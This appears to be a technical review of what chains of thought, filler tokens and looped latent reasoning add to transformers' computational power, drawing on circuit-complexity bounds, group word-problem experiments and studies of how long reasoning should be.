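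If TC0 does not contain every problem that a computer can solve with about log n bits of memory, a vote over polynomially many constant-length chains cannot achieve an accuracy noticeably above one half on all such graphs. This is because the chains run in parallel and the vote adds only one majority gate, so the whole procedure is still a shallow circuit. One chain of polynomial length, however, always finds the answer.

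To study longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues assume that each step can at most look up the neighbours of one node. If the graph consists of two separate paths of 100 links each, 99 lookups are enough to find the answer. With 49 or fewer, accuracy is exactly one half, and taking a vote over any number of such attempts does not improve it.

The exponential gap comes from a graph with many junctions, each connected to the next by a short route and a route twice as long. Here each lookup must also start from a node already found. A single chain almost always succeeds if it can make slightly more than twice as many lookups as there are links in the shortest path. With fewer than 1.5 times as many lookups as links, each chain does hardly better than guessing, and the number of chains needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

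A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a short chain finds the path only if it picks the short route at each of ten junctions, with a chance of one half each time, and otherwise guesses the answer. It finds the path once in 1,024 attempts on average, so its accuracy is about 50.05%. A majority vote would need around 200,000 such chains to be right two-thirds of the time.

The limit of one lookup per token is an unproven assumption about transformers. A network with enough layers can follow several links in one pass by repeatedly doubling the number of links each pointer spans, as networks trained on k-hop tasks do. The exponential gap therefore applies to models that explore a graph node by node. In experiments, small transformers and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model needed many more votes to compensate for slightly shorter chains, within a certain range of chain lengths.

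### Filler tokens add width

Some of the benefit of a chain of thought might come from the extra positions rather than from the tokens' content. One way to test this is to place filler tokens, also called pause tokens, between the question and the answer. These are meaningless symbols such as dots.

Dots give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but they don't carry results back to the first layer. All the dots are known in advance, so the network can process them together in a single pass, and the longest sequence of dependent steps is still L layers long.

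*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) shows what pause tokens add to transformers whose vectors have a dimension that grows only as log n. With a polynomial number of pause tokens, these transformers compute exactly AC0 at constant precision and exactly TC0 at logarithmic precision. The construction uses one pause token for each gate and each wire of a circuit, and evaluates each level of gates with two layers, much like the transformer that runs a circuit described in its prompt.

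London and Kanade proved that, at constant precision and with a separate network allowed for each input length, transformers can compute strictly more functions with pause tokens than without. They could not prove the same at logarithmic precision, because mathematicians know too little about the limits of TC0. At either precision, transformers with pause tokens stay within TC0, so they cannot solve the word problem of A5 unless TC0 equals NC1.

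*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that trained transformers can use filler tokens on simple mathematical tasks. The networks needed training examples whose steps could happen in parallel. When the training data combined filler tokens with chains whose steps depended on the particular problem, the filler tokens gave no benefit at input lengths 12 and 14. At length 10, one network exceeded 95% accuracy, but it got 93% with only a tenth of the filler tokens, so it seems to have made little use of them.

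London and Kanade found that performance on parity also depends on training. Two-layer networks that learned only from the final answer did no better than chance at any length tested, from 20 to 300 bits. The researchers then added labels to the pause tokens, such as whether the string contained at least five ones. Networks trained with these labels did better on long strings than networks without pause tokens, even ones that could attend in both directions.

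More recent language models get some benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested the open-weight models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On questions that require adding two facts, 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 21.1% to 24.1%, and counting up to 50 raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler before the question did not help. This fits the explanation that the model uses the extra positions to work on the question, because in a left-to-right model, positions before the question have no access to it.

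### Loops and latent thought

Another way to add steps, called latent thought, is to return whole vectors to the first layer instead of tokens. A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly over all positions. Coconut, a related method, uses the model's final vector as the next input. A token for one of 60 arrangements carries 5.9 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can carry up to 65,536 bits.

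In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) prove that, for a computation made of many small operations, the number of tokens in a chain of thought grows with the number of operations. The number of loops in a looped transformer grows only with the length of the longest sequence of operations that depend on each other, because each loop can do all the independent operations at once.

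The result for circuits uses the classes TCᵏ, which are like TC0 except that depth may grow as (log n)ᵏ. With logarithmic precision and wide enough vectors, (log n)ᵏ loops compute exactly TCᵏ, while the same number of chain tokens stays within TCᵏ⁻¹. Loops are therefore strictly more powerful at these lengths if TCᵏ⁻¹ and TCᵏ differ. The limit on chains holds because a shallow circuit can replace each block of log n tokens by trying every possible version of it, so only (log n)ᵏ⁻¹ blocks have to run in sequence. This shortcut doesn't work for loops, because their vectors have far too many possible values to try.

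In experiments on word problems with 64 moves, looped networks scored 0.8% with four loops and 100% with six. The pairing method also takes six rounds for 64 moves. Networks using a chain of thought scored 0.8% with 16 tokens and 100% with 32. A score of 0.8% matches guessing among 120 answers, which suggests that the group was S5. Counting odd moves would have doubled that score, but the failing networks seem not to have learned even that, perhaps because it requires computing parity.

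The comparison counts steps, although a loop step takes more arithmetic than a chain step. Each loop step recomputes every position, while each chain step computes only one new position. Xu and Sato argue that the two kinds of step take similar amounts of time on modern hardware, which can process many positions at once. Their theorems also allow a different network for each input length.

Chains have an advantage when randomness helps. For example, a model that samples its tokens can estimate how many settings of some switches meet a set of conditions by trying random settings and counting the successes. A looped model makes no random choices until it produces an output token. Xu and Sato prove that chains can approximate some counts that latent thought cannot, provided that some problems with an efficient randomised method of this kind have no efficient deterministic one.

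### Does training find such chains?

Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find the networks they construct. Training is easiest when researchers write the chains themselves. Li and colleagues did this for several tasks, including repeated squaring, where the network keeps squaring a number modulo a prime. Starting from 3 with the prime 7, the chain begins 2, 4, 2. With a chain, one layer was enough to learn this task. For S5, networks with a chain learned the task well, but one-pass networks that received the same partial results only as labels did not, so the benefit came from reusing the results rather than from the extra information in the labels.

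Small errors matter more in long chains. If each token is right 99.9% of the time and the model never corrects a mistake, a chain of 1,000 tokens is entirely right only 37% of the time. With a long enough chain, the constrained optimum has zero loss on these tasks, so all such errors are part of the training gap. Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network predicted every token of the chain correctly.

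What the chain records also matters. In graph experiments by Mirtaheri and colleagues, a chain could list either just the nodes on the shortest path or every node visited during a search. The shortest path takes fewer tokens, but the model must identify the correct branch at each junction before writing the next node. Networks trained on shortest-path chains did barely better than guessing. A search can continue after a wrong turn, so each step requires less information.

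It is harder to explain how a model could discover a chain that nobody has shown it. Models can sometimes do so through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that chains gradually got longer during reinforcement learning on their graph tasks. He and colleagues trained small transformers to solve word problems using a chain, both with and without this method.

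Other proofs concern training. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) analyses how attention changes during training and proves that transformers can learn chains that generalise to longer problems. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) studies a task that a single-layer transformer can solve with a long enough chain, but that no transformer of fixed depth can solve with a constant number of chain tokens unless TC0 = NC1. According to its title, training that rewards only the final answer leads transformers to reason only if the data is right, so success depends on the data as well as on the architecture.

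## Do models need their chains where the theory says they should?

A chain of thought gives a transformer more serial steps, but the model may not depend on the chain, since it could already have its answer before writing it. Researchers test this by letting a model finish its chain, replacing the chain with other text and making the model answer immediately. He et al. derived limits on what such experiments can find. These limits depend on the task's ceiling, which is the best accuracy a shallow circuit can reach.

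### Three theorems about a finished chain

Running a transformer any fixed number of times is still a shallow computation, because stacking a fixed number of constant-depth circuits produces another constant-depth circuit. No choice of parameters lets such a procedure exceed the expressivity limit.

The necessity theorem covers replacements that do not depend on the chain, such as dots, random tokens or copies of the question. With such a replacement, accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, because removing the chain also removes the results of the passes that wrote it, of which there may have been a thousand. The model has only a single pass over the question and the replacement text.

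The depth theorem limits how closely a shallow procedure can imitate the model's chains. If forged chains had nearly the same probabilities as the model's own, the model would answer nearly as well from them. But forging a chain and answering from it is also a shallow procedure, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. The average difference between forged and real chains, on a scale from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1 (no chain in common), must therefore be at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model that solves 90% of long A5 problems, the difference is at least about 0.88. The tokens of a successful chain must build on each other over a number of rounds that grows with the input.

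The locality theorem concerns the final pass, which reads the chain and produces the answer. That pass is shallow, so some shallow circuit can recover the answer from the question and the finished chain at least as accurately as the model does. All the serial work therefore has to happen before the chain ends. The same reasoning limits models that grade chains in one pass. They can check a chain if each step follows from earlier ones by a shallow computation, but not if the chain skips serial work that the grader would have to redo.

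### Small networks on word problems

He and colleagues trained networks with two, four or eight layers from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 random moves. Some networks learned to write the running product after each move and then give the answer. Others had to answer in one pass, but were trained with the correct running product at every position as an extra label.

On A5, the networks with a chain were right every time at all lengths up to 128 moves. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the chain, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%, about the same as guessing (1/60, or 1.67%). Reinforcement learning did not prevent this drop. The researchers took networks that had only partly learned to write the chain and rewarded them for correct final answers on sequences of 32 moves. After this training, the networks' accuracy was 71% to 80% with their chains and 1.4% to 1.9%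 without them.

The necessity theorem requires such a drop on long A5 sequences if TC0 and NC1 differ in the way the ceiling assumes. However, the chain-trained networks, which had never been trained to answer without a chain, also fell to the guessing rate on Z60 and A4 × Z5, where the ceiling is 1. The networks that learned to answer in one pass are therefore a better test, and their accuracy on A5 depended on the number of layers.

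| Layers | Accuracy on A5 in one pass | Moves tracked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | collapses at 16 moves | about 8 |
| 4 | collapses at 64 moves | about 30 |
| 8 | still 0.886 at 64 moves | about 110 |

The last column gives the longest opening stretch over which the network named the running product correctly at least 90% of the time at every position. This stretch hardly changed when the whole sequence got longer, as expected if a pass has a fixed number of serial steps. Each time the number of layers doubled, the stretch became slightly less than four times as long. If every extra layer had added one round of pairing, going from four layers to eight would have made it 16 times as long. Nobody has proved how far the best eight-layer network could get, so we don't know whether 110 moves is close to the constrained optimum.

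Other results suggest that training is a limit. Four-layer networks trained to write only every second running product did no better than guessing, even though each pass only had to combine the previous product with two moves. A network of the same depth could track about 30 moves in one pass when it had labels for all of them. Labels seem to matter a great deal, since networks that answered in one pass and learned from the final answer alone stayed at the guessing rate even on Z60 with eight moves.

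### What remains after counting

In some groups, the order of moves matters, but counting them still determines part of the answer. In A4, the group of even rearrangements of four objects, there are three ways to split the objects into two pairs, and each rearrangement rotates these splits by zero, one or two places. The rotations can be added in any order, and their total has three possible values. Moves of the five-position dial in A4 × Z5 can also be added in any order, so counting distinguishes 3 × 5 = 15 outcomes among 60 possible answers. This leaves four answers per outcome, so a network that counts and then guesses among them is right a quarter of the time.

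In general, the answers that counting cannot tell apart differ by products of commutators. If [G, G] is the group that all the commutators of G generate, the accuracy of counting and then guessing is

1 / |[G, G]|

where the bars denote the number of elements. In Z60 every commutator does nothing, so [G, G] has one element and counting gives the full answer. In A5 the commutators generate all 60 elements, so counting gives no information. The table compares these values with the four-layer networks that answered in one pass.

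| Group | Answers left after counting | Predicted accuracy | Ceiling on long inputs | Measured at 128 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| A4 × Z5 | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | about 0.25 |
| A5 | 60 | 0.017 | 0.017 | about 0.017 |

Counting and then guessing would give the results seen on all three groups, while the ceiling differs from the result on A4 × Z5 by 0.75. In repeated runs on that group, the networks chose the right set of four answers at least 99.9% of the time and the right answer within the set 25% of the time. A shallow circuit could pick out the right answer with further rounds of counting, as it can for the game piece on a ring, but training did not produce such a circuit.

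This weakens the evidence from A5. A class limit would produce low accuracy on long sequences, but so would training that could find only the part of the answer that counting determines. The networks did more than count on short sequences, since with four layers they tracked about 30 moves of A5. Beyond that range, only A4 × Z5 distinguishes the two explanations, and the networks' failure on it is a training gap.

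On S5, even learning the counting part depends heavily on training. To reach the ceiling of 1/60, a network has to compute the parity of the number of odd moves. When trained with labels for every running product, networks learned this in all eight runs at 128 moves but in only five of eight at 64 moves. Without those labels, networks at 16 to 64 moves never learned it, even after 120,000 training steps.

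### Open models fail after four moves

The researchers also gave the word problem in ordinary language to Qwen3 models, open-weight models from 2025 with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt names 60 orientations of an object, states where each rotation leads from every orientation, and gives the starting orientation and the list of rotations to apply. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens before answering. In the control condition, the same number of filler tokens replaced what they had written.

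On A5, no model exceeded 3% accuracy with filler or without any chain, while the largest model reached 62% on four rotations with its chain. The controls suggest that this is not the clear case of the necessity theorem it appears to be on its own. The table gives the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter model with its chain and with filler.

| Task | Ceiling on long inputs | 4 steps: chain / filler | 8 steps: chain / filler |
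|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 1/60 | 0.62 / 0.01 | 0.29 / 0.01 |
| Z60 | 1 | 0.60 / 0.01 | 0.14 / 0.01 |
| A4 × Z5 | 1 | 0.65 / 0.03 | 0.24 / 0.01 |
| Counting marked items | 1 | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.38 |

The model fails without its chain on all three groups, although a shallow circuit solves two of them. A depth limit also can't explain failure on only four rotations, because combining them in pairs takes two rounds and these models have dozens of layers. On parity, a model with 14 billion parameters determined the result of four coin flips 99% of the time with its chain and 46% of the time with filler, although four flips allow only 16 different inputs.

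He and colleagues state in their appendix that they wrongly expected almost no drop in accuracy on the two solvable groups and the counting task. They explain that the theorems only set an upper limit on accuracy after the chain is removed. When that limit is 1, the theorems allow anything from no drop to a drop to the guessing rate. The models evidently solve all three word problems by stepping through the rotations, whether or not a shortcut exists. The experiment therefore shows that the models depend on their chains, but the class limit does not explain why.

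### Mathematics problems have no known ceiling

Reasoning models also lose most of their accuracy on competition mathematics when filler replaces their chains. On MATH-500, three distilled DeepSeek models and the largest Qwen3 model lost between 52 and 60 percentage points. On AIME, a harder competition, the Qwen3 model lost 82 points on the 2024 edition and 69 on the 2025 edition. With filler, the models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, and the largest model solved the most.

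The necessity theorem guarantees a loss of at least the original accuracy minus the ceiling. If a benchmark had a ceiling of 0.90 and a model scored 0.95, the guaranteed loss would be 5 points. With a ceiling of 1, there would be no guaranteed loss. The ceilings of these benchmarks are unknown. It isn't clear how to define them, because a ceiling describes what happens as inputs grow, and a benchmark is a fixed set of problems. The measured losses therefore show how much the models rely on their chains, but not how much of that reliance any shallow circuit would share.

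When the Qwen3 model kept only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of its chain on AIME 2024 and the rest was replaced, its accuracy was 13%, 33% or 60%. The kept part already stated the right answer in 16%, 38% and 68% of cases. Shuffling a chain's sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points on any model and benchmark, presumably because some sentence still stated the answer. Shuffling individual tokens reduced accuracy to about the level of an empty chain, although the answer still appeared intact in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains.

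A drop after shuffling is hard to interpret, though. He and colleagues constructed two networks that write identical chains and always answer correctly. When the chains are shuffled, they still contain the same information for both networks, but only one network keeps answering perfectly, because it picks the most frequent token. The other gives a fixed answer whenever the chain is in the wrong order.

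The pattern also held for models trained further with a random reward. One of them, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, scored 87% on MATH-500 with its chain and 23% with filler. But three other trained models gave the same forced answers whatever replaced the chain, and the researchers left these models out of the main comparison.

### Chains can connect facts that never appear together

*Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) offers an explanation based on training data rather than depth. A text about France usually names its capital, and a text about Paris may describe the climate, but few texts about France describe the climate of its capital. When asked about that climate, a model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can combine two associations it has learned well. To answer directly, it would need an association it has rarely or never seen.

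In probabilities, suppose that A affects C only through B. Then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) P(B | A)

and a learner that has seen A with B and B with C can estimate the sum even if it has never seen A with C. Prystawski and colleagues proved that this helps for a simple learner whose training examples contain only neighbouring variables from a chain. The learner minimises its prediction loss plus a penalty that pulls its estimates towards even odds. For neighbouring variables, its estimates lie between the true probabilities and even odds. For other pairs, the data exerts no pull, so it predicts even odds.

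Suppose each variable is 0 or 1 and takes the same value as its predecessor 90% of the time. The true probability that C is 1 when A is 1 is then

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If the penalty reduces the learned 0.9 to 0.8, going through B gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while a direct prediction gives 0.50. The chain's estimate is much closer to the true value, even though it contains the errors of both steps.

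To test the idea in transformers, the researchers generated networks of 100 variables with random dependencies. They trained a ten-layer transformer on a million samples from each of ten such networks. Most samples contained a variable and its near neighbours, with some left out at random. The two variables in each test pair depended strongly on each other but never appeared together in training. The transformer estimated one from the other, either directly or after generating intermediate variables that it selected itself.

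Intermediate variables reduced the error substantially when the training samples came from true neighbourhoods. They gave little or no benefit when each sample contained nearly all the variables, or when the samples grouped variables that had little influence on each other, because in the latter case the model never learned reliable steps to connect. Generating irrelevant variables did not help either, which counts against the idea that extra tokens alone were enough. Direct predictions were almost perfect for strongly related pairs that appeared together in training, with a mean squared error of about 0.004.

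Local training also needed less data. Using intermediate steps, the locally trained model closely matched the true probabilities after about 120 million tokens. A model that saw all variables together, including the test pairs, needed more than three times as much training to do as well without steps.

This is itself an optimality explanation, because it derives its prediction from the best solution to a stated learning problem. The constraint is in the data, and the learner in the theorem can choose any probability distribution, so the explanation doesn't depend on any limit on depth or circuit size.

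### How to tell the two explanations apart

The accounts differ on whether better training data can remove the need for a chain. If a model needs one only because its data separates the relevant facts, putting those facts together should be enough. But if TC0 and NC1 are different classes, as conjectured, no training data could remove the need on long A5 sequences. The accounts also differ on how length matters, since a limit on serial steps matters more as the number of dependent steps grows, while a missing association can make even a two-step question hard.

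The experiments on 100 variables fit the account of Prystawski and colleagues, because the relation between any two variables is a small table that a model could store and use in one pass. The A5 experiments with small networks fit it less well, because accuracy still collapsed beyond a certain length even though the training data was not local in the same sense. The sequences were random, and every running product had a label.

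The data account could be extended to A5, but rarity alone does not explain the difference between A5 and Z60. *Step-by-step analogical reasoning in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chains help in mathematics because any particular problem is rare in training while the individual steps are common. This is also true of A5, which has only 3,600 products of two elements but an astronomical number of long sequences. However, Z60 has just as many sequences, and the networks learned it in one pass with the same kind of labels.

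For the Qwen3 models, the data account looks more promising. Ordinary text rarely gives four rotations followed immediately by their combined result, so a model may never have learned to produce it in one pass. That would explain why the models fail equally on groups inside and outside TC0. It would also fit the earlier finding that fine-tuned models could not combine two invented facts without writing out the intermediate one. Testing this would require training Qwen3 on direct answers to Z60 and A5 problems of several lengths. The data account predicts improvement on both groups, while the serial-computation account predicts that only Z60 will keep improving as the sequences grow.

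Russin and colleagues tested how separated the training data must be before direct answers fail. They trained transformers on analogies between positions in a five-by-five grid, with the position symbols divided into two groups. Networks that answered directly struggled with analogies across the groups only when these made up less than one in a thousand of the training analogies, so even rare examples seem to be enough for direct answers in this task. Networks that first wrote a symbol for the relation could solve the cross-group analogies even below that level. In Llama language models, step-by-step prompts tended to help with analogies between distant topics, but one of the five models did worse with these prompts.

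They also considered interference, in which misleading similarities between words make it hard to process several relations at once. In their experiments, people who could view a puzzle in different groupings switched groupings more often when the misleading similarities were strong. A chain that handles one relation at a time could help with interference even if every fact is familiar and a shallow circuit exists.

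### Chains help on many shallow tasks

Longer reasoning often improves results on practical tasks, but it is expensive. Developers now let users set how much a model reasons. According to *Exstill* (2026), raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a recent open-weight model, from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports only small gains in accuracy from higher effort across tasks. For GPT-5.5 on a set of graduate-level science questions, going from high to extra-high effort increased reasoning's share of the cost from 77% to 86%.

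*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) compared recent open models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning improved the models' choice of components for a mechanical simulation, but lengthened their answers from a few dozen tokens to a few thousand.

Such comparisons rarely test a single pass, because a model with its reasoning switched off can still write out a solution. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) gives an example from formal mathematics, where a program can check each proof. One attempt per problem with full reasoning solved 34.8% of a standard collection, while several attempts per problem without the reasoning block solved 36.4% with about a quarter of the tokens. Each of those attempts still wrote a proof, which is a chain of dependent steps, and the checker identified the correct ones.

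Chains of thought also help on some problems that a shallow circuit can solve. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which language models chose between gambles. With a chain of thought, the models almost always chose the gamble with the highest expected value. Without one, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. Yet an expected value is a sum of products, which TC0 circuits can compute, so a benefit from reasoning does not show that a task is serial. It is safer to infer that a task has a shallow solution when a model succeeds in one pass on long, varied inputs.

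### How long should a chain be?

Even if a chain is necessary, an optimal reasoner would not make it longer than it is worth. Let a(T) be the accuracy with T tokens, v the value of a correct answer and c the price of a token. Resource-rational analysis then recommends the T that maximises

v · a(T) − c · T

so the model should continue as long as the expected gain from more tokens exceeds their price.

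In the DeepSeek figures, if a question takes one unit of tokens at low effort, each correct answer takes about 1.5 units on average. High effort uses an extra 1.5 units per question and adds 0.092 correct answers, so each additional correct answer requires about 16 units, or 11 times the low-effort average. Which effort level is optimal therefore depends on what the user needs. The extra tokens may be well worth using for someone who needs a proof to be right, but they would be wasted on sorting emails.

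Some researchers look for waste within a single chain. *Think or Not?* (2025) divides a chain into steps and measures how much information each one adds. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) treats every paragraph break as a decision to continue or stop. When a model continues even though its chain already supports the answer, the method generates shorter correct continuations and trains the model to prefer them. Methods like these can remove text that contributes nothing, but they need a value for c to decide when a small contribution is worth having.

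The depth theorem also limits how much a chain can be shortened. On a serial task, a model can drop the parts that a shallow procedure could fill in, but it cannot compress the rest into a fixed number of tokens without losing accuracy. He et al. conjecture that long A5 problems need at least on the order of n / log n tokens.

### Switching strategies on harder problems

Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) asked in *Are More Tokens Rational?* whether models balance effort and accuracy even when training doesn't reward them for saving tokens. Their task gives a model several on-or-off variables and a list of trials, each with an outcome. The model knows the logical rule, such as AND, and has to find which two variables it applies to. It can test each possible pair against all the trials, or go through the trials one at a time and eliminate the pairs each rules out.

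The researchers generated 3,000 problems with 3 to 16 variables and gave them to two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Next-Thinking, and their instruction-tuned counterparts. Another language model classified the strategies, agreeing with human labels 86% of the time. The models mostly tested pairs one by one when there were few variables, and shifted towards elimination as the number of variables grew. More trials shifted them slightly back towards testing pairs. These factors explained only a modest part of the variation, with a pseudo-R² of 0.16.

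The models used elimination less often for XOR, which is true when exactly one of the two variables is on. Hu and colleagues consider this rational, arguing that XOR trials rule out fewer pairs, but a small calculation suggests otherwise. Sixteen variables form 120 pairs. Suppose eight variables are on in a trial and all pairs are equally likely to be the right one.

| Rule | Pairs left if the outcome is true | Pairs left if it is false | Expected number left |
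|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 28 | 92 | 77 |
| XOR | 64 | 56 | 60 |

On average, the XOR trial rules out more pairs, but elimination may still be harder with XOR because the remaining pairs are harder to describe. After a true AND trial, a model can discard the eight variables that were off. After a true XOR trial, all 16 variables remain possible, and the model must keep track of the fact that the pair takes one from each half. An optimality explanation would have to specify how difficult this tracking is before looking at the models' choices. Hu and colleagues did not do so, so their results show that the models adapt to the task, but not that they adapt optimally.

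Models that had to answer directly failed on all but the smallest problems. A complexity-class limit doesn't explain this either, since a shallow circuit can check every pair against every trial at once. When models could reason first, the number of characters they wrote grew in proportion to both the number of variables and the number of trials, and was higher for XOR. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this growth may reflect difficulty keeping track of intermediate results rather than a decision about how much effort to spend.

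### Comparison with human thinking time

Token use can also be compared with the time people take. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda et al., 2025) made this comparison for DeepSeek-R1 on seven reasoning tasks, as reported in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026). Within a task, the correlation between the length of the model's chain and human response time averaged 0.57, which corresponds to about a third of the variation between problems. Across the seven task averages, the correlation was 0.97.

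Later studies had mixed results. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people took more time on longer questions, with a correlation of 0.67. The number of reasoning tokens OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used still tracked people's response time after the researchers controlled for question length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared models and people on 50 invented words. o4-mini used more tokens on the items that took people longer, but the study did not find this pattern across models in general.

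Hu and Wang looked at finer differences in arithmetic, such as whether an addition involves carrying. In 47 of 48 comparisons, GPT-OSS models wrote more tokens for the version expected to be harder, which makes it less likely that they write at length regardless of the problem. Hu and Wang also cite earlier work in which the correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34 when models were trained to imitate a reasoning model's chains instead of by reinforcement learning.

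However, agreement with people is weak evidence of optimal allocation. People do not always spend their time well, and a fixed procedure can produce the same correlation without weighing whether extra steps are worthwhile. For example, if a list of moves doubles in length, a model that writes one running product per move will write twice as much, and a person working through the list will take about twice as long. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) also warns that such correlations do not show that humans and models use similar algorithms.

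Varying the penalty on token use would be a better test. Under a heavier penalty, an optimal reasoner would first cut the tokens that help least, so its chains should shrink more on some problems than on others. Hu and Wang tried something close to this by running GPT-OSS at three effort levels, and the correlations with human times stayed almost the same. But the effort setting barely changed chain length, and made practically no difference on arithmetic. Hu and Wang had noted beforehand that stable correlations would mean little in that case. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would be a better candidate, since its average answer on AIME 2026 grows from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens as effort rises from 25 to 100.

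## Are expressivity classes precise enough to test an optimality account?

An optimality explanation is testable only if it rules out some result that an experiment could produce. Membership in TC0 rules out very few such results, and a sceptic can argue that it rules out none.

### What a class leaves open

Classes such as TC0 describe circuit families as the input length grows without limit, so replacing the circuits for the first million lengths with any others would leave a family in the same class. At any one length, a large enough circuit can be a lookup table of every input and its answer. Every experiment stops at some length, so no set of measurements can show that a network computes something outside TC0.

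Real models also have a maximum input length; Kolaitis and Sengupta give the example of 256,000 tokens. The class alone therefore places no limit on what such a model can do. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their own bound does not stop practical transformers from solving difficult problems when n is relatively small.

Theorists cannot prove which side of the line many tasks fall on. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026), in *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, studied an example from educational software, which has to judge whether a student is ready for an advanced topic. Suppose the topic has three prerequisites, each of these has three of its own, and so on down to a bottom row of n topics. A student masters a topic above that row if she has mastered at least two of its three prerequisites. The task is to determine from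 her results on the bottom row whether she masters the topic at the top.

An NC1 circuit solves this by working up the tree one level at a time. Nobody has proved that TC0 circuits can't solve it, and Liu and colleagues point out that such a proof would separate TC0 from NC1. They obtain a proven lower bound on depth for monotone circuits, in which changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. But transformers are not monotone, and general threshold circuits can compute the functions used to prove this bound with much less depth.

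Even if the classes differ, the task may be easy on most inputs. The majority of a, b and 0 is a AND b, and the majority of a, b and 1 is a OR b. The tree can therefore evaluate any NC1 formula if some of the results in the bottom row are fixed, so the conjecture implies that every TC0 family gets some input wrong. Yet a circuit that only checks whether the student passed most of the bottom row does well on random results. With nine topics, it is right in 458 of the 512 possible cases, or 89%. It fails on cases such as 111 100 100, where the student passed five of the nine topics but has a majority in only one group of three.

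The class also depends on how theorists model the network. Parity lies outside AC0, the class for constant precision, but inside TC0, the class for logarithmic precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta add that the way layer normalisation is modelled can drastically change what a transformer can express. Experiments do not easily settle which model is right. In experiments by He and colleagues, four-layer networks learned to compute parity in one pass, with the running parity as an extra training label at every position. Accuracy reached at least 99.7% in 15 of 18 runs on strings of 8 to 256 bits. These results do not rule out the constant-precision class, because its accuracy ceiling for parity approaches one half only as strings get longer. For 256 bits and a circuit of depth 3 with n² gates and κ = 1, the formula gives a ceiling of exactly 1, which rules out no level of accuracy.

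Finally, an upper bound can only predict failures. Every network it covers must get some input wrong on a task outside the class, but the bound is consistent with any accuracy from chance to perfect on a task inside it.

### Three places to put the blame

The upper bound implies that a network's loss cannot be lower than the constrained optimum. An optimality explanation also requires that the loss not be much higher. Failure on an easy task therefore counts against the explanation, even though it is consistent with the bound.

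A wrong prediction can have three causes. The theorem's assumptions may not hold for the network, for example because TC0 equals NC1 or because the proof assumes fewer bits per number than the network has. The optimality claim may be wrong because the stated task and constraint did not shape the behaviour. Or training may have failed to reach the optimum. Ku and colleagues warn that the test can also mislead, since a model may have an ability but still fail because of how a question is phrased or scored.

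Researchers can test whether training caused a failure by changing only the training. If the same architecture then succeeds, as some networks did on S5 when given labels for every running product, the earlier failure came from training. If no change helps, the cause remains unknown, because an untried method might work. A defender of an optimality explanation can therefore always blame training, but each failed attempt makes that defense less plausible.

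### What each remedy costs

Theorists can avoid the lookup-table objection by proving limits at a finite size. The communication bound does this for one layer, without relying on any unproven conjecture. But real models have dozens of layers, and the corresponding theorem for several layers applies only to impossibly long prompts.

Average-case ceilings remove the problem of rare hard inputs, but they require a conjecture and a task in which any input can be disguised as a random one. Word problems of groups have this property, whereas there is no obvious way to disguise inputs for the tree of prerequisites. The ceilings also hold only from some unknown length onwards, and longer inputs make training harder. At 256 moves, the training budget of He and colleagues was too small even for Z60, where the ceiling is 1. A low score on A5 at that length would therefore be weak evidence about depth.

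C-RASP, the language of counting programs, predicts successes as well as failures, but only in whether a network generalises to longer inputs. The proofs also idealise rounding or the way the network learns. Constructions such as the one for k-hop questions also predict successes, if training finds them.

Constraints derived from the form of attention give the most detailed predictions, down to individual attention weights. So far, these predictions cover small networks on simple tasks, and the researchers chose the formula partly because it matched their earlier observations.

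| Constraint | Prediction | Result that would refute it | What the refutation would strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication bound | one layer that can pass on 66,048 bits errs on at least 17% of two-step questions about 10,000 mothers | a lower error rate | the theorem's assumptions, such as the number of bits |
| Average-case ceiling | accuracy of 1/60 on long random sequences in A5 | higher accuracy that persists as sequences grow | the conjecture about TC0 and NC1 |
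| Construction for k hops | six layers are enough for 16 hops | failure with six layers | the assumption that training succeeds |
| C-RASP with positions, task outside | no generalisation on parity | reliable success on much longer strings | the optimality claim that training favours simple solutions |
| C-RASP with positions, task inside | generalisation on majority | failure after training on long enough strings | the assumption that training succeeds |
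| C-RASP of limited depth | strings with k alternating runs need k − 2 layers | perfect accuracy at all lengths with one layer fewer | the theorem's assumptions about rounding and positions |
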